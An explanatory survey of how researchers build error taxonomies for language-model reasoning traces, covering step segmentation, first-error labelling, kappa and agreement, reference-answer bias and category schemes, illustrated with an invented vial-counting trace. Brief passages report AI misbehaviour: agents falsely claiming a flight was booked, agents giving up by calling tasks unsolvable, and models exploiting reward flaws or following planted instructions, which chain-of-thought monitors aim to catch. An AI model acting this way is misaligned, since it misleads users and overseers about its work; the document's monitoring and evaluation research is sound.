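# Building error taxonomies for reasoning traces: categories, annotator agreement, coverage and harm

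## What a taxonomy of reasoning errors is for

A taxonomy of reasoning errors is a set of defined categories for the mistakes language models make while working through a problem. Most current models write before they answer: they restate the question, calculate, recall facts and change approach. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. When the answer is wrong, or when someone has reason to distrust a right one, a person or a second model can read the trace, mark the faulty passages and sort them into categories such as miscalculations, misread questions and unsupported claims.

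A test score doesn't show why a model got questions wrong. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that final-answer accuracy gives little help in diagnosing or debugging the process behind an answer. For example, a model could score 70% because it can't divide or because it misreads the questions, and the score would be the same in both cases.

### Traces and steps

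Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish the query (everything the model receives, including any retrieved documents), the trace, and the answer. Most methods cut the trace into steps, each of which receives one label. The easiest way is to cut at every sentence or blank line. But models format their text differently, so one model's step may contain a single sum and another's a whole paragraph. Some researchers therefore ask a language model to make the cuts.

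Agents, which are models that use tools over many turns, produce a longer record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the full record, including tool calls and their results, a "transcript" or "trace" and distinguishes it from the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

Providers differ in how much of a reasoning trace they let people read. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven providers in March 2026. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral gave developers the raw text through their APIs, OpenAI and Google gave summaries, and xAI gave neither. Annotators who work from a summary can label only the errors that still appear in it.

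### A specimen

A short invented example is enough to show most of the difficulties. A clinic has 12 boxes of 40 vials and uses 15 vials a day, six days a week. How many full weeks does the stock last? The clinic uses 90 vials a week, 480 divided by 90 is about 5.3, and so the answer is 5. A model writes:

1. 12 x 40 = 480.
2. Fifteen a day is 105 a week.
3. 480 / 105 is about 4.9.
4. Wait, it is about 4.57.
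5. Such vials keep for a year, so expiry does not matter.
6. The stock lasts 4 full weeks.

Step 2 causes the wrong answer. The multiplication is correct (15 x 7 is 105), but the clinic uses vials on six days, not seven. This is the first error, the earliest step with a false claim. Step 3 contains a division slip, which step 4 corrects. The slip would not have changed the result anyway, since 4.9 also rounds down to 4. Step 5 is unsupported, because nothing in the problem gives a shelf life, but no later step uses it. Step 6 follows correctly from the steps before it and is false only because of step 2, which makes it a propagated error.

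Someone who counts only the root cause will find one error in the trace, while someone who counts everything that was false or unsupported when it was written will find at least four. People often disagree about whether to count the repaired slip. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026), which applies error labels to the steps of translation traces, separates errors that persist from those that arise during exploration and that the model drops by the end.

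### Annotation

Annotators label the steps of a trace using a codebook, which defines each category, gives rules for the boundaries between categories, and includes examples. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used an influential early set of instructions for labeling mathematical reasoning. A step is neutral if it is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. It is positive if it also makes progress towards the solution. All remaining steps are negative. The annotators could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, and in the second phase of the project they stopped at the first negative step.

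In the clinic problem, annotators label step 1 positive and step 2 negative, and leave steps 3 to 6 unlabeled. This is quick and locates the first error, but it doesn't record what kind of error it was, and the claim about shelf life goes unexamined.

An error taxonomy sorts the negatives into categories, and annotators start to disagree about which category applies. One person might label step 2 as misreading the question, another as miscalculation, and a third as a false assumption (that the clinic opens every day). Each label is defensible, so a codebook needs a precedence rule, for example that misreading takes precedence whenever the arithmetic is right but the numbers come from a wrong reading.

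### Who uses error categories

Developers use error taxonomies to decide what to fix. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practical guide based on a course for engineers and product managers, recommends reading traces and writing free-form notes on whatever looks wrong, then grouping the notes into a "failure taxonomy" and counting each group. It suggests annotating at least 30 traces by hand and continuing to around 100 or more, until new traces stop revealing new failures. It advises beginners to note the first failure in each trace, since earlier errors cause later ones.

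Some of the failures that turn up this way aren't the model's. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, until a researcher found faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and it was given a less restrictive harness. Other failures, such as giving up, don't look like reasoning errors in the ordinary sense and have no obvious place in a taxonomy built around false statements. The UK's AI Security Institute reviewed transcripts of its own agent tests and found that several agents often gave up on difficult tasks. About 30% of their messages contained some version of "this can't be solved with the information provided".

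A second group of users trains process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only its answer. The usual training label, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), is the position of the first error, because it is unclear what "correct" means for later steps. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, generate this kind of data. They take a chain of logic that a symbolic prover has verified, corrupt one step with an error of a known type, and recompute the later steps so that they are consistent with the mistake. The clinic trace follows roughly this pattern after step 2.

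*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether a step scorer benefits from knowing the kind of error as well as whether there is one. Its model, PathFinder-PRM, first judges each step for mathematical errors and for inconsistency with the question or earlier steps, then uses those judgements to score the step. It reached 67.7 on PRMBench, a test of fine-grained error detection, against 65.5 for the best earlier model of its type. A version without separate error categories still scored 67.3, while a version that did not split error detection from scoring fell to 64.9. Most of the benefit seems to have come from checking a step for errors before scoring it. Separating the two categories added little, but two categories are a weak test of what a richer taxonomy could do.

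Labels can also directly affect what a model learns to write. In the second training stage of *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a judge model labels every step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion or error. Useful steps raise the reward and the other four kinds lower it. On one training set, this stage cut the average response from 6,948 tokens (word fragments) to 5,815, while accuracy changed little, from 65.9% to 66.4%. The category boundaries matter because, if the judge labels repairs like step 4 as "reversion", training discourages the model from correcting itself in its written reasoning.

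The third group reads traces to detect problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) defines chain-of-thought monitoring as one language model inspecting another's reasoning and flagging what it finds. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that when models exploit flaws in their reward, manipulate data or follow planted instructions, this is often explicit in their traces. Monitors therefore need categories for intentions as well as for mistakes.

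For all of these users, a label describes only the text of the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence that a trace reflects a model's internal computation does not by itself show that a monitor can catch problems by reading it, or vice versa. The label "misread the question" is a safe description of step 2 but a guess about what happened inside the model.

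### Three tests, and how to read an agreement score

A taxonomy can fail in three main ways. Annotators working independently may label the same traces differently (poor agreement). Real errors may fit no category except "other" (poor coverage). Or the labels may not predict outcomes that matter, such as a wrong answer or harm to a user (poor predictive validity).

Agreement needs a little arithmetic, because people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

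kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Kappa's denominator is the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement, and its numerator is how much of that gap the annotators closed. Suppose two people judge 100 steps and each marks 20 as errors. If they marked steps at random, we would expect both to mark 4 steps (0.2 x 0.2) and both to pass 64 (0.8 x 0.8), so chance agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 84 steps, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. Despite this 84% agreement, both annotators marked only 12 of the 28 steps that at least one of them marked as errors.

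A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Cohen's kappa summarises agreement between two observers on a nominal scale, where the categories have no order (Warrens, 2014, *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*). Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 allow more annotators and also use 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but they estimate chance differently, so 0.7 on one measure is not equivalent to 0.7 on another.

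Published agreement scores for labelling traces are often modest. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) classifies traces by style of reasoning (formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined) and reports a kappa of 0.29 for the reasoning model's traces, which rose to 0.48 under a revised scheme. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), three people used five categories to label 100 mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its apparent commitment to an answer. Their AC1 was 0.71, and most of their disagreements were between the same two categories.

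An average agreement score can hide large differences between types of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a scorer for systems that search for documents, reason about them and answer. The research team's own step labels matched the labelling model's 84% of the time. A separate comparison with a frontier model gave a kappa of 0.82 on answer steps and 0.52 on search steps. On reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether the text offered "new useful information", kappa was 0.12, hardly better than chance. The kappas compare models, so they can't show how far two people would agree, but the question is clearly hard to apply consistently.

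### Passing two tests and failing the third

Labels can be consistent and still miss most errors. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on synthetic school mathematics in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic, and failed only because some quantity came from the wrong inputs. A program would apply a taxonomy with two categories, bad format and bad arithmetic, with perfect consistency and find no errors in most of those invalid traces. It would also pass step 2 of the clinic trace.

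Annotators can also raise agreement by discarding the hard cases. The test set in *ReasoningLens* (2026) consists of 130 traces with deliberately inserted errors, and reviewers kept an example only if each error unambiguously fit exactly one of five categories. This is sensible for a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but it doesn't show how well the categories would fit errors that occur naturally.

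A taxonomy may fail on agreement even when it does well on coverage and harm. For most small and medium-sized companies, hamel.dev recommends giving a single domain expert the final say on every label, and suggests measuring kappa only when a team really needs several annotators. That expert might catch every error and assign labels that predict customer complaints very well, while a colleague using the same codebook might assign quite different labels. This is workable for a product team as long as the expert stays, but not for a researcher who wants to compare error rates across models or laboratories.

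A taxonomy can lack predictive validity even when the labelling looks excellent. Suppose a codebook has two categories, "wrong number" and "unsupported statement". Annotators would have little trouble agreeing on the clinic trace, and every error in it would fit a category. But "wrong number" would cover both step 2, which makes the final answer wrong, and step 3, which doesn't affect it. A count of wrong numbers would then be a poor guide to wrong answers, and the link between the two is weaker than one might expect in any case.

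The obvious remedy is to label errors by whether later steps depend on them, but that makes labelling harder. Chen and colleagues built an automatic detector that similarly marks steps as faulty when they rely on a step it has already flagged. Across 13 test traces, 44% of its false alarms were steps flagged for this reason. In one trace, wrongly flagging a sound statement early on led it to flag a run of 18 steps.

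The outcome that the labels are supposed to predict also matters. Step 5 has no effect on the number of weeks, so a taxonomy designed to predict wrong answers could ignore it. But a clinic manager who concludes from the trace that the vials keep for a year may use expired stock.

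## Deciding what counts as an error and what annotators label

The clinic trace contains one error or at least four, depending on how a team counts. Before writing any categories, the team has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, which flaws count as errors, how to treat the steps after a mistake, and whether annotators should know the right answer. These decisions determine which errors enter the taxonomy.

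### Cutting the trace into steps

Researchers don't agree on what a reasoning step is. *TRACES* (2026), which describes a way to stop a model's reasoning early, lists four common ways to divide a trace: by token or sentence, by paragraph, at special markers the model writes as it reasons, or by asking a model to choose the divisions.

Most teams split reasoning traces into steps at blank lines. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), this can split a piece of code, a multi-line derivation, or a list of cases. *StepWiser* (2025) describes a related problem, in which an explanation ends up in one step and its equation in the next. An annotator then has to judge the equation separately from its explanation.

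The fixes vary in how much work they take. *Reasoning Jury* cuts only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. For *PROCESSBENCH*, a collection of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts looked for the first error, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed every line break and asked a language model to put paragraph breaks back in. The model altered the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team threw out solutions whose final answers had changed. *StepWiser* goes further and trains the reasoning model to mark off its own steps, each of which should be a complete logical leap or a self-contained part of the solution.

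For long traces, simple rules can do almost as well as a model. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cuts at transition words that are typical of each reasoning model. On 545 traces, with about 62 segments each, 91.5% of the segments matched those of GPT-5 Mini, and nearly all the rest were too long rather than too short. (The comparison is with another model's cuts, so it doesn't show that a person would cut in the same places.)

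Shorter steps are more likely to contain only one thing to label, but they give annotators more steps to work through. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted paragraphs by the mental process they express, and 82.2% of the paragraphs contained exactly one process. In a sample of 100 traces, switching from paragraphs to sentences raised the share of single-process segments from 73.2% to 89.0% and the number of segments per trace from about 112 to 182. These categories describe thinking rather than errors, but I expect the trade-off to be similar for errors.

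In the clinic trace, whether annotators can label a self-correction depends on how the trace is divided into steps. If steps 3 and 4 were one paragraph ("480 / 105 is about 4.9. Wait, it is about 4.57"), the error and its correction would share a label, and annotators would have to call the whole step right or wrong. Step 5 is already a problem because it combines an unsupported claim (the vials keep for a year) with an inference from it (expiry doesn't matter), and only the claim is in doubt. A sensible minimum is to divide the trace so that no step contains both a claim and its retraction.

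Some steps, such as "Let us consider this approach", make no claim. Chen and colleagues split traces into sentences and then use a model to filter out those with nothing to check. Without such a filter, a long trace contains many steps that annotators can easily agree on, which can inflate the raw agreement rate.

### Which flaws count

PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Its negative label covers false steps, unreasonable steps, and correct steps that are hard to check. This is defensible for training a reward model, since a developer may want steps to be clear as well as true, but an error taxonomy built from these labels would mix mistakes with poor exposition.

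Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators a list of four kinds of error: mathematical (wrong calculations or formulas), logical (invalid deductions, unwarranted assumptions), conceptual (misunderstood ideas) and completeness (missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity). Annotators could also go beyond the list and use their own expertise. They didn't record which kind of error they found, because the team considered such categorisation intractable. This is discouraging for anyone building a taxonomy, since the annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics.

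*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a September 2026 study by Will Yeadon and colleagues, uses the narrowest of these definitions. Its target is the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, about the physics or mathematics, or about the trace's earlier reasoning. The study collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions in numbered steps, with one logical operation per step.

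Under the Durham rules, a false claim counts as an error even if it doesn't affect the answer or the model corrects it later. A plausible claim without support doesn't count, and neither does a skipped derivation, unless what follows is wrong. Annotators received one boundary example. In it, a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the trace gives the height as 2R, and later steps use 2R consistently. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final number. Step 2 is still the first error. The team chose the earliest false step over the most damaging one because judging damage would require a second, less reliable decision.

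Step 2 of the clinic trace is an error under all three definitions, but they treat a corrected version differently. Suppose the model had written "90 a week", divided correctly, added its remark about shelf life and answered 5. Under the Durham rules, annotators would pass this trace unless someone could show that the vials don't keep for a year. Zheng and colleagues' annotators could call the remark an unwarranted assumption. Under PRM800K's definition, the label depends on whether the annotator finds the remark reasonable and easy to check.

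The main reason to leave out unsupported claims is that annotators may disagree about them. Every trace leaves something unjustified, so annotators would need a threshold for how much justification is enough. The reason to count them is that a reader may act on them, as the clinic manager might. A team that cares about harm could give unsupported claims their own label, which would record them without adding them to the count of false statements.

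Omissions are hard to label because they don't occur at a particular step. In an example from the PRM800K annotation instructions, a solution to x² + x = 0 divides by x and answers x = -1. The division is valid as long as x isn't 0, so the error falls on the final answer, which is presented as complete even though x = 0 was never considered. The same approach would work for a clinic trace that ignored the sixth-day limit without mentioning it. Annotators would mark the first step whose result is false because the limit was left out.

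Annotators also need a rule for exploration. In the Durham study, a model may propose an approach, test it and drop it without penalty, but a false claim made along the way is still an error. For example, the clinic model might have tried to work box by box ("40 / 15 is about 2.7 days per box") and then gone back to the total because this was clumsy, which would count as exploration. If the model had written 3.7 days, annotators would mark the step as an error, even though nothing later depends on it. The PRM800K instructions require more judgement, since annotators accept a reasonable attempt that fails but reject an obvious dead end. The Durham rule is easier to apply, but it treats a slip in an abandoned branch as seriously as one that ruins the answer.

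### After the first error

*Let's Verify Step by Step* stopped labelling at the first mistake partly to keep a comparison simple. It compared reward models trained on step labels with others trained on final answers, and labelling past the first mistake would have increased the step-trained models' information advantage. Stopping there also kept labelling costs down.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of 2,186 traces from PaLM 2, an older Google model. Its annotators skipped everything after the first logical error in a trace because a later step can follow correctly from an earlier mistake. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the earliest error for the same reason.

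When annotators stop early, they don't label later errors, such as the division slip in the clinic trace. A taxonomy built on their labels will over-represent the kinds of error that tend to come early, which probably include misread questions.

Self-correction makes this worse. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the First Error* that the usual training data for process reward models is labeled as if a solution cannot recover from its first mistake, whereas newer reasoning models often do recover. They tested three publicly available reward models on solutions with correct final answers. The models judged 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions without mistakes to be correct, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of those that contained a mistake and a correction. Some of this drop may be harmless, since a scorer should mark down a real mistake even if the solution recovers. But a drop from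 79% to 27% suggests that at least one of the models handles recovery very badly.

The problem also grows as questions get harder. Yang and colleagues counted words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" in their model's solutions and found an average of 2.5 on grade-school problems and 12.0 on problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

They propose two rules for labelling the later steps. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect. Under error cessation, a step that fixes the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct. When choosing among eight candidate answers on a set of 500 problems, a reward model trained on these labels scored slightly higher than one trained on the same solutions labelled only up to the first error (78.6% against 76.4%). When the first-error model was trained on extra solutions, so that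 both models had the same number of labels, it matched the other on that set and trailed by one or two problems out of 30 on the AIME. Labelling past the first error therefore provides more useful training data per solution, but there's little evidence that each label is more useful.

The two rules also conflict on step 4 of the clinic trace, which corrects the division from step 3 but still relies on the mistaken 105 from step 2. I think the propagation rule should take precedence, because the number in step 4 is still wrong for this clinic, but a codebook would have to state this explicitly.

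Several other schemes record more than right or wrong:

- *ViRectify* (2025), which deals with reasoning about videos, links each propagated error to the step it came from.
- *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) splits each step into a premise and a conclusion. A wrong premise with a wrong conclusion is a "Compounded Failure", and a flawed premise with a correct conclusion is "Fortuitous Correctness". With 6 boxes instead of 12, the clinic model's seven-day week would have led to the correct answer by luck, since 240 / 105 and 240 / 90 both round down to 2.
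- *When to Intervene?* (2026) treats an error by an agent as an event with an onset, a point (if any) at which the agent recognises it, and a point (if any) at which it recovers. The division slip starts at step 3, and the model recognises and fixes it at step 4. The seven-day week starts at step 2 and never ends.

The table applies three of these approaches to the whole trace.

| Step | First error only | Propagation and cessation (Yang and colleagues) | Links to the source (*ViRectify*) |
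| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. 480 vials | correct | correct | no error |
| 2. 105 a week | first error | incorrect | new error |
| 3. About 4.9 | no label | incorrect | from step 2, plus a new slip |
| 4. About 4.57 | no label | incorrect if propagation wins | from step 2 |
| 5. Keeps for a year | no label | depends on the rule for unsupported claims | new error or none |
| 6. 4 full weeks | no label | incorrect | from step 2 |

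For a taxonomy, I'd favour labelling every new error, marking propagated errors as such without giving them a category, and recording separately whether the model repaired the error. Counting propagated steps as full errors would make the seven-day week look like four mistakes. This is harder for annotators because they have to trace dependencies between steps. Four of the nine experienced users whom Chen and colleagues surveyed reported trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a trace branched or contained self-corrections. If the budget doesn't allow for this work, first-error labels are a reasonable fallback for short solutions, but they work poorly for long traces in which the model often reconsiders its steps.

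### How often people agree on the place

Annotators can agree almost perfectly about the first error in a trace. In BIG-Bench Mistake, annotators without special expertise reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.979 on sorting words, 0.998 on tracking shuffled objects, 0.996 on logical deduction and 0.984 on arithmetic. But Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous, and the traces averaged only 5 to 12 steps, so the scores don't show that the first-error rule will work on hard material.

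Zheng and colleagues used harder problems, up to Olympiad level. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution only if three experts eventually agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly for lack of this agreement.

Discarding solutions on which experts disagree produces reliable labels for a benchmark, but it selects easier cases. Experts quickly agree on an obvious error, but their votes split when two steps are both defensible as the first error or when they disagree about whether a gap in a proof matters. Among the solutions that were kept, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of error-free solutions to grade-school problems but only 47.8% of erroneous solutions to the hardest problems, 26.6% of which needed all five experts. The discarded solutions were presumably even harder to label.

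The selection also makes agreement look better than it was. Weighted by the number of solutions, the published figures show that the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions the team kept. Because the team discarded 30%, that is roughly 46% of everything the experts labelled. An error taxonomy developed on the kept solutions would probably do worse on ambiguous errors, which most need a codebook.

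The Durham team kept its difficult cases, and its pilot is the most useful evidence I know of on which questions people can answer consistently. The lead author labelled nine traces as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled 18 traces. They recorded whether the final answer was right, which step contained the first error, how coherent the trace was, and what type of error it contained. The pairwise agreement reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* was:

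| Question | Pairwise agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 0.859 |
| Which step is the first error, within one step? | 0.643 |
| Which step is the first error, exactly? | 0.434 |

These rates are not corrected for chance. Allowing a difference of one step makes accidental matches more likely, so the rise from 0.434 to 0.643 doesn't necessarily show that annotators were nearly right when they disagreed. When the team later gave language models the same allowance, the success rate expected from random guessing rose more than the models' actual success rate did.

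The team dropped the error-type field because two categories accounted for 74.5% of the 98 labels. It also dropped the coherence rating, since 92.2% of those judgements had the same value. The error-type result shows that a list of categories can look reasonable on paper but do little to separate errors in practice. I don't think it proves that error types don't work, because most physics errors may be of two kinds, and 18 traces are too few to tell. Annotators' discussions showed that exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement, so the final rules address it explicitly.

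In the main study, annotators still disagreed about where errors occurred. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately labelled all 237 through a structured debate. The physicists and the models agreed on whether an error existed in 79.3% of the 174 shared traces. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. That is about 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

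Annotators may agree more easily on agents' records. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs of systems where several language-model agents work together on web tasks. For each run, three annotators chose the main category of failure from a list of four and identified the point responsible, defined as the earliest event where the error is both actionable and connected to the failure.

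All three annotators chose the same category in 85.6% of runs and the same point in 73.9%, and at least two chose the same point in 95.9%. The kappa for category was 0.62. Kappa isn't defined for the points, because every run has its own set of them, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Raw agreement was higher for the category, but annotators had only four categories to choose from, so they were much more likely to agree by chance on a category than on one point in a long run. The kappa should also be treated with some caution, because together with a pairwise agreement of 89.9% it implies chance agreement of about 73%. That would require one category to take most of the labels, but no category holds more than 38% of the final labels, which a fourth annotator set.

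Pairwise agreement on the exact point works out at about 81%, nearly twice the rate in the Durham pilot. I suspect two things helped. A run consists of separate events, such as an agent's decision, a tool call and the tool's result, and the guidelines specified which type of event to label for each type of failure. The annotators also knew that every run had failed, so they never had to decide whether an error existed. Even so, the category for repeated or stalled progress had a kappa of only 0.374. Luan and colleagues address this with a rule that a single justified retry doesn't count as repetition, which is much the same boundary as the one between exploration and error.

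### Whether annotators see the answer

PRM800K's annotators saw the final answer but no worked solution. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the answer could help them clear up their own misunderstandings, while a worked solution might have biased them towards one particular path. Zheng and colleagues supplied both because their experts were slower and less accurate when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. They still told the experts to check every step.

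Annotators who see a reference answer may compare answers instead of checking the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tests this on language models in its main experiment, where eight models looked for the first error in the 237 traces, with and without a reference answer that the prompt described as correct. With the answer, their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty traces they flagged and the share of sound traces they passed) rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from traces with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 0.299. On the 24 traces that reached the right answer despite an error, that share changed by -0.083, with a 95% interval from -0.196 to 0.030.

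The team then changed only the supplied answer. For traces with wrong conclusions, the team told seven of the models that the trace's own answer was correct. The share of these traces they flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true answer and 0.389 lower than with no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had located the exact error without seeing an answer, it now passed the trace. Pairing sound traces with a false answer raised the share flagged by 0.580. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the model blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, apparently because the false answer implied there was an error.

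Human annotators may be less suggestible than this, and the experiment didn't test them. But reference answers are often wrong. The Durham team closely reviewed 99 questions and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or unphysical. If the answer key for the clinic problem said 4, because its author had also forgotten the day off, an annotator who trusted it would probably pass step 2. Even a correct answer can lead annotators to flag the wrong step. When given one, the eight models flagged a step after the true first error 34.7% of the time, up from 20.9%, as one might expect from someone working backwards from a wrong result.

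This kind of checking misses the errors in the 24 traces with right answers. In eight of them the model repaired the error or made it in an exploratory branch, in seven the error was in a supplementary claim, and in seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't affect the result. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. Most of these errors were minor, at least for the purpose of answering the question. But the physicists and the lead author had access to the reference answers, and the paper acknowledges that this could have led them to miss subtle errors in traces that ended correctly, so the true number may be higher than 24.

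A compromise is to have annotators label a trace without the answer, then revise their labels after seeing it. When the eight models worked this way, they located the exact first error in 41.8% of faulty traces, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% when they never saw it. They also withdrew some correct flags on traces that reached the right answer despite errors, so a team that tries this with people should keep both the original and revised labels.

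## Error categories from step-by-step mathematics annotation

Most of the categories available to annotators for labelling errors come from mathematics, because researchers who train and test step scorers have mostly worked on mathematical problems. Their lists range from two categories to nine, but they largely divide up the same few kinds of mistake.

### From nine categories to four criteria

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, drew up an early list after reading language models' solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning. They needed it to test a set of automatic scores for reasoning. It has nine types:

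- Grammar: faulty or unconventional language.
- Factuality: a detail about an object or a named entity doesn't match the problem.
- Hallucination: information that the problem doesn't supply and that is irrelevant or wrong.
- Redundancy: information that nobody needs to answer the question, even if it is true.
- Repetition: a paraphrase of an earlier step.
- Missing step: the reasoning lacks something required for the correct answer.
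- Coherency: steps contradict each other or don't hang together.
- Commonsense: the model lacks general knowledge, such as that all ducks are birds.
- Arithmetic: a mistake in calculation.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, use only two properties. A step is valid if it contains no mistake in calculation or logic, and redundant if it is valid but does nothing to solve the problem. Both come from PRM800K's positive, neutral and negative labels. Their scorer, ReasonEval, estimates the probability of each label for a step. The validity score is the sum of the positive and neutral probabilities, and the redundancy score is the neutral probability alone. This works for ranking solutions, but the "invalid" category doesn't separate the kinds of mistake a developer might want to tell apart.

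The survey by Lee and Hockenmaier proposes four criteria meant to cover factual questions as well as mathematics:

- Factuality: reliable sources support the step. The narrow version, groundedness, asks whether the step agrees with the query, including its numbers and constraints. The wider version also covers facts that the query doesn't mention.
- Validity: the step contains no logical error. In mathematics this usually means that the calculation or inference is correct.
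- Coherence: earlier steps supply what this step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it explains the 42.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the correct final answer.

A step can fail several of these at once, so annotators don't need a precedence rule, but they have to answer four questions about every step.

The meanings of category names also vary between papers. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) grades traces from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. Three of the four names match the survey's, but a trace also loses factuality points for incorrect interpretations and unsupported assumptions. In *ROSCOE*, factuality covers only agreement with the problem. Comparing "factuality error" rates across papers therefore requires checking the definitions first.

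### The same mistakes under different names

Several later sets group errors by causes that a teacher would recognise. *ErrorRadar* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,500 school mathematics problems with pictures and uses five categories: visual perception (misreading a diagram), calculation, reasoning, knowledge, and misinterpretation of the question. The errors were made by pupils, not models. For each problem, the team took the most common wrong answer, and annotators worked out the steps that led to it.

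Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, used five similar categories to classify a reasoning model's failed attempts at AIME problems: problem comprehension, conceptual, reasoning, calculation, and output generation. The last covers answers in the wrong format and text that degenerates into endless repetition. It accounted for 0.7% of errors when the model reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the language of the question, which ranged from French to Telugu, so a category that looks useless on one set of traces can matter on another.

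*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), the test that Pala and colleagues used for their step scorer, has nine sub-categories in three groups. Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning. Soundness covers statements that contradict established facts (empirical soundness), steps that contradict each other (step consistency), theories applied in a domain where they don't hold (domain consistency), and false statements made with unwarranted certainty (confidence invariance). Sensitivity covers missing conditions (prerequisite sensitivity) and subtly altered statements that still look right (deception resistance). The ninth sub-category, multi-solution consistency, tests whether a scorer accepts several correct solutions to the same problem, so it isn't an error category.

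*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) uses only three categories for faulty answers: logic, computing and expression. The table matches categories across five of the sets, but only approximately, because their definitions rarely coincide.

| Kind of mistake | Golovneva and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Lee and Hockenmaier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
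| Wrong calculation | arithmetic | empirical soundness | calculation | computing | validity |
| Invalid inference | coherency, if steps conflict | step consistency, if steps conflict | reasoning | logic | validity |
| Misread problem | factuality | empirical soundness | misinterpretation | logic | factuality |
| Wrong fact or formula | commonsense | domain consistency | knowledge | logic | factuality |
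| Something left out | missing step | prerequisite sensitivity | no category | expression or logic | coherence |
| Unneeded step | redundancy, repetition | redundancy, circular logic | no category | expression | utility |

Every set of categories has an obvious place for calculation mistakes, but the sets differ on where omissions belong. Liang and colleagues treat a missing step as an expression error, a surface flaw that leaves the mathematics intact, but treat a missing case as a logic error. Zheng and colleagues include both in their completeness category.

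Song and colleagues' categories overlap more than they appear to in the table. By their own definitions, circular logic is a form of redundancy, and both domain inconsistency and overconfident errors are special cases of contradicting the facts. Step 2 of the clinic trace ("Fifteen a day is 105 a week") would fit at least four categories, because it contradicts the facts of the problem, the model writes it with complete confidence, it leaves out the six-day condition, and it looks right at a glance.

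This overlap did little harm to the benchmark because nobody had to classify the errors. GPT-4o received a correct solution and instructions to insert an error of a given type, so the type was known in advance. Five volunteers checked 10% of the items and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. But each label is the error type GPT-4o was asked to insert, and an annotator who saw only the result might choose a different one.

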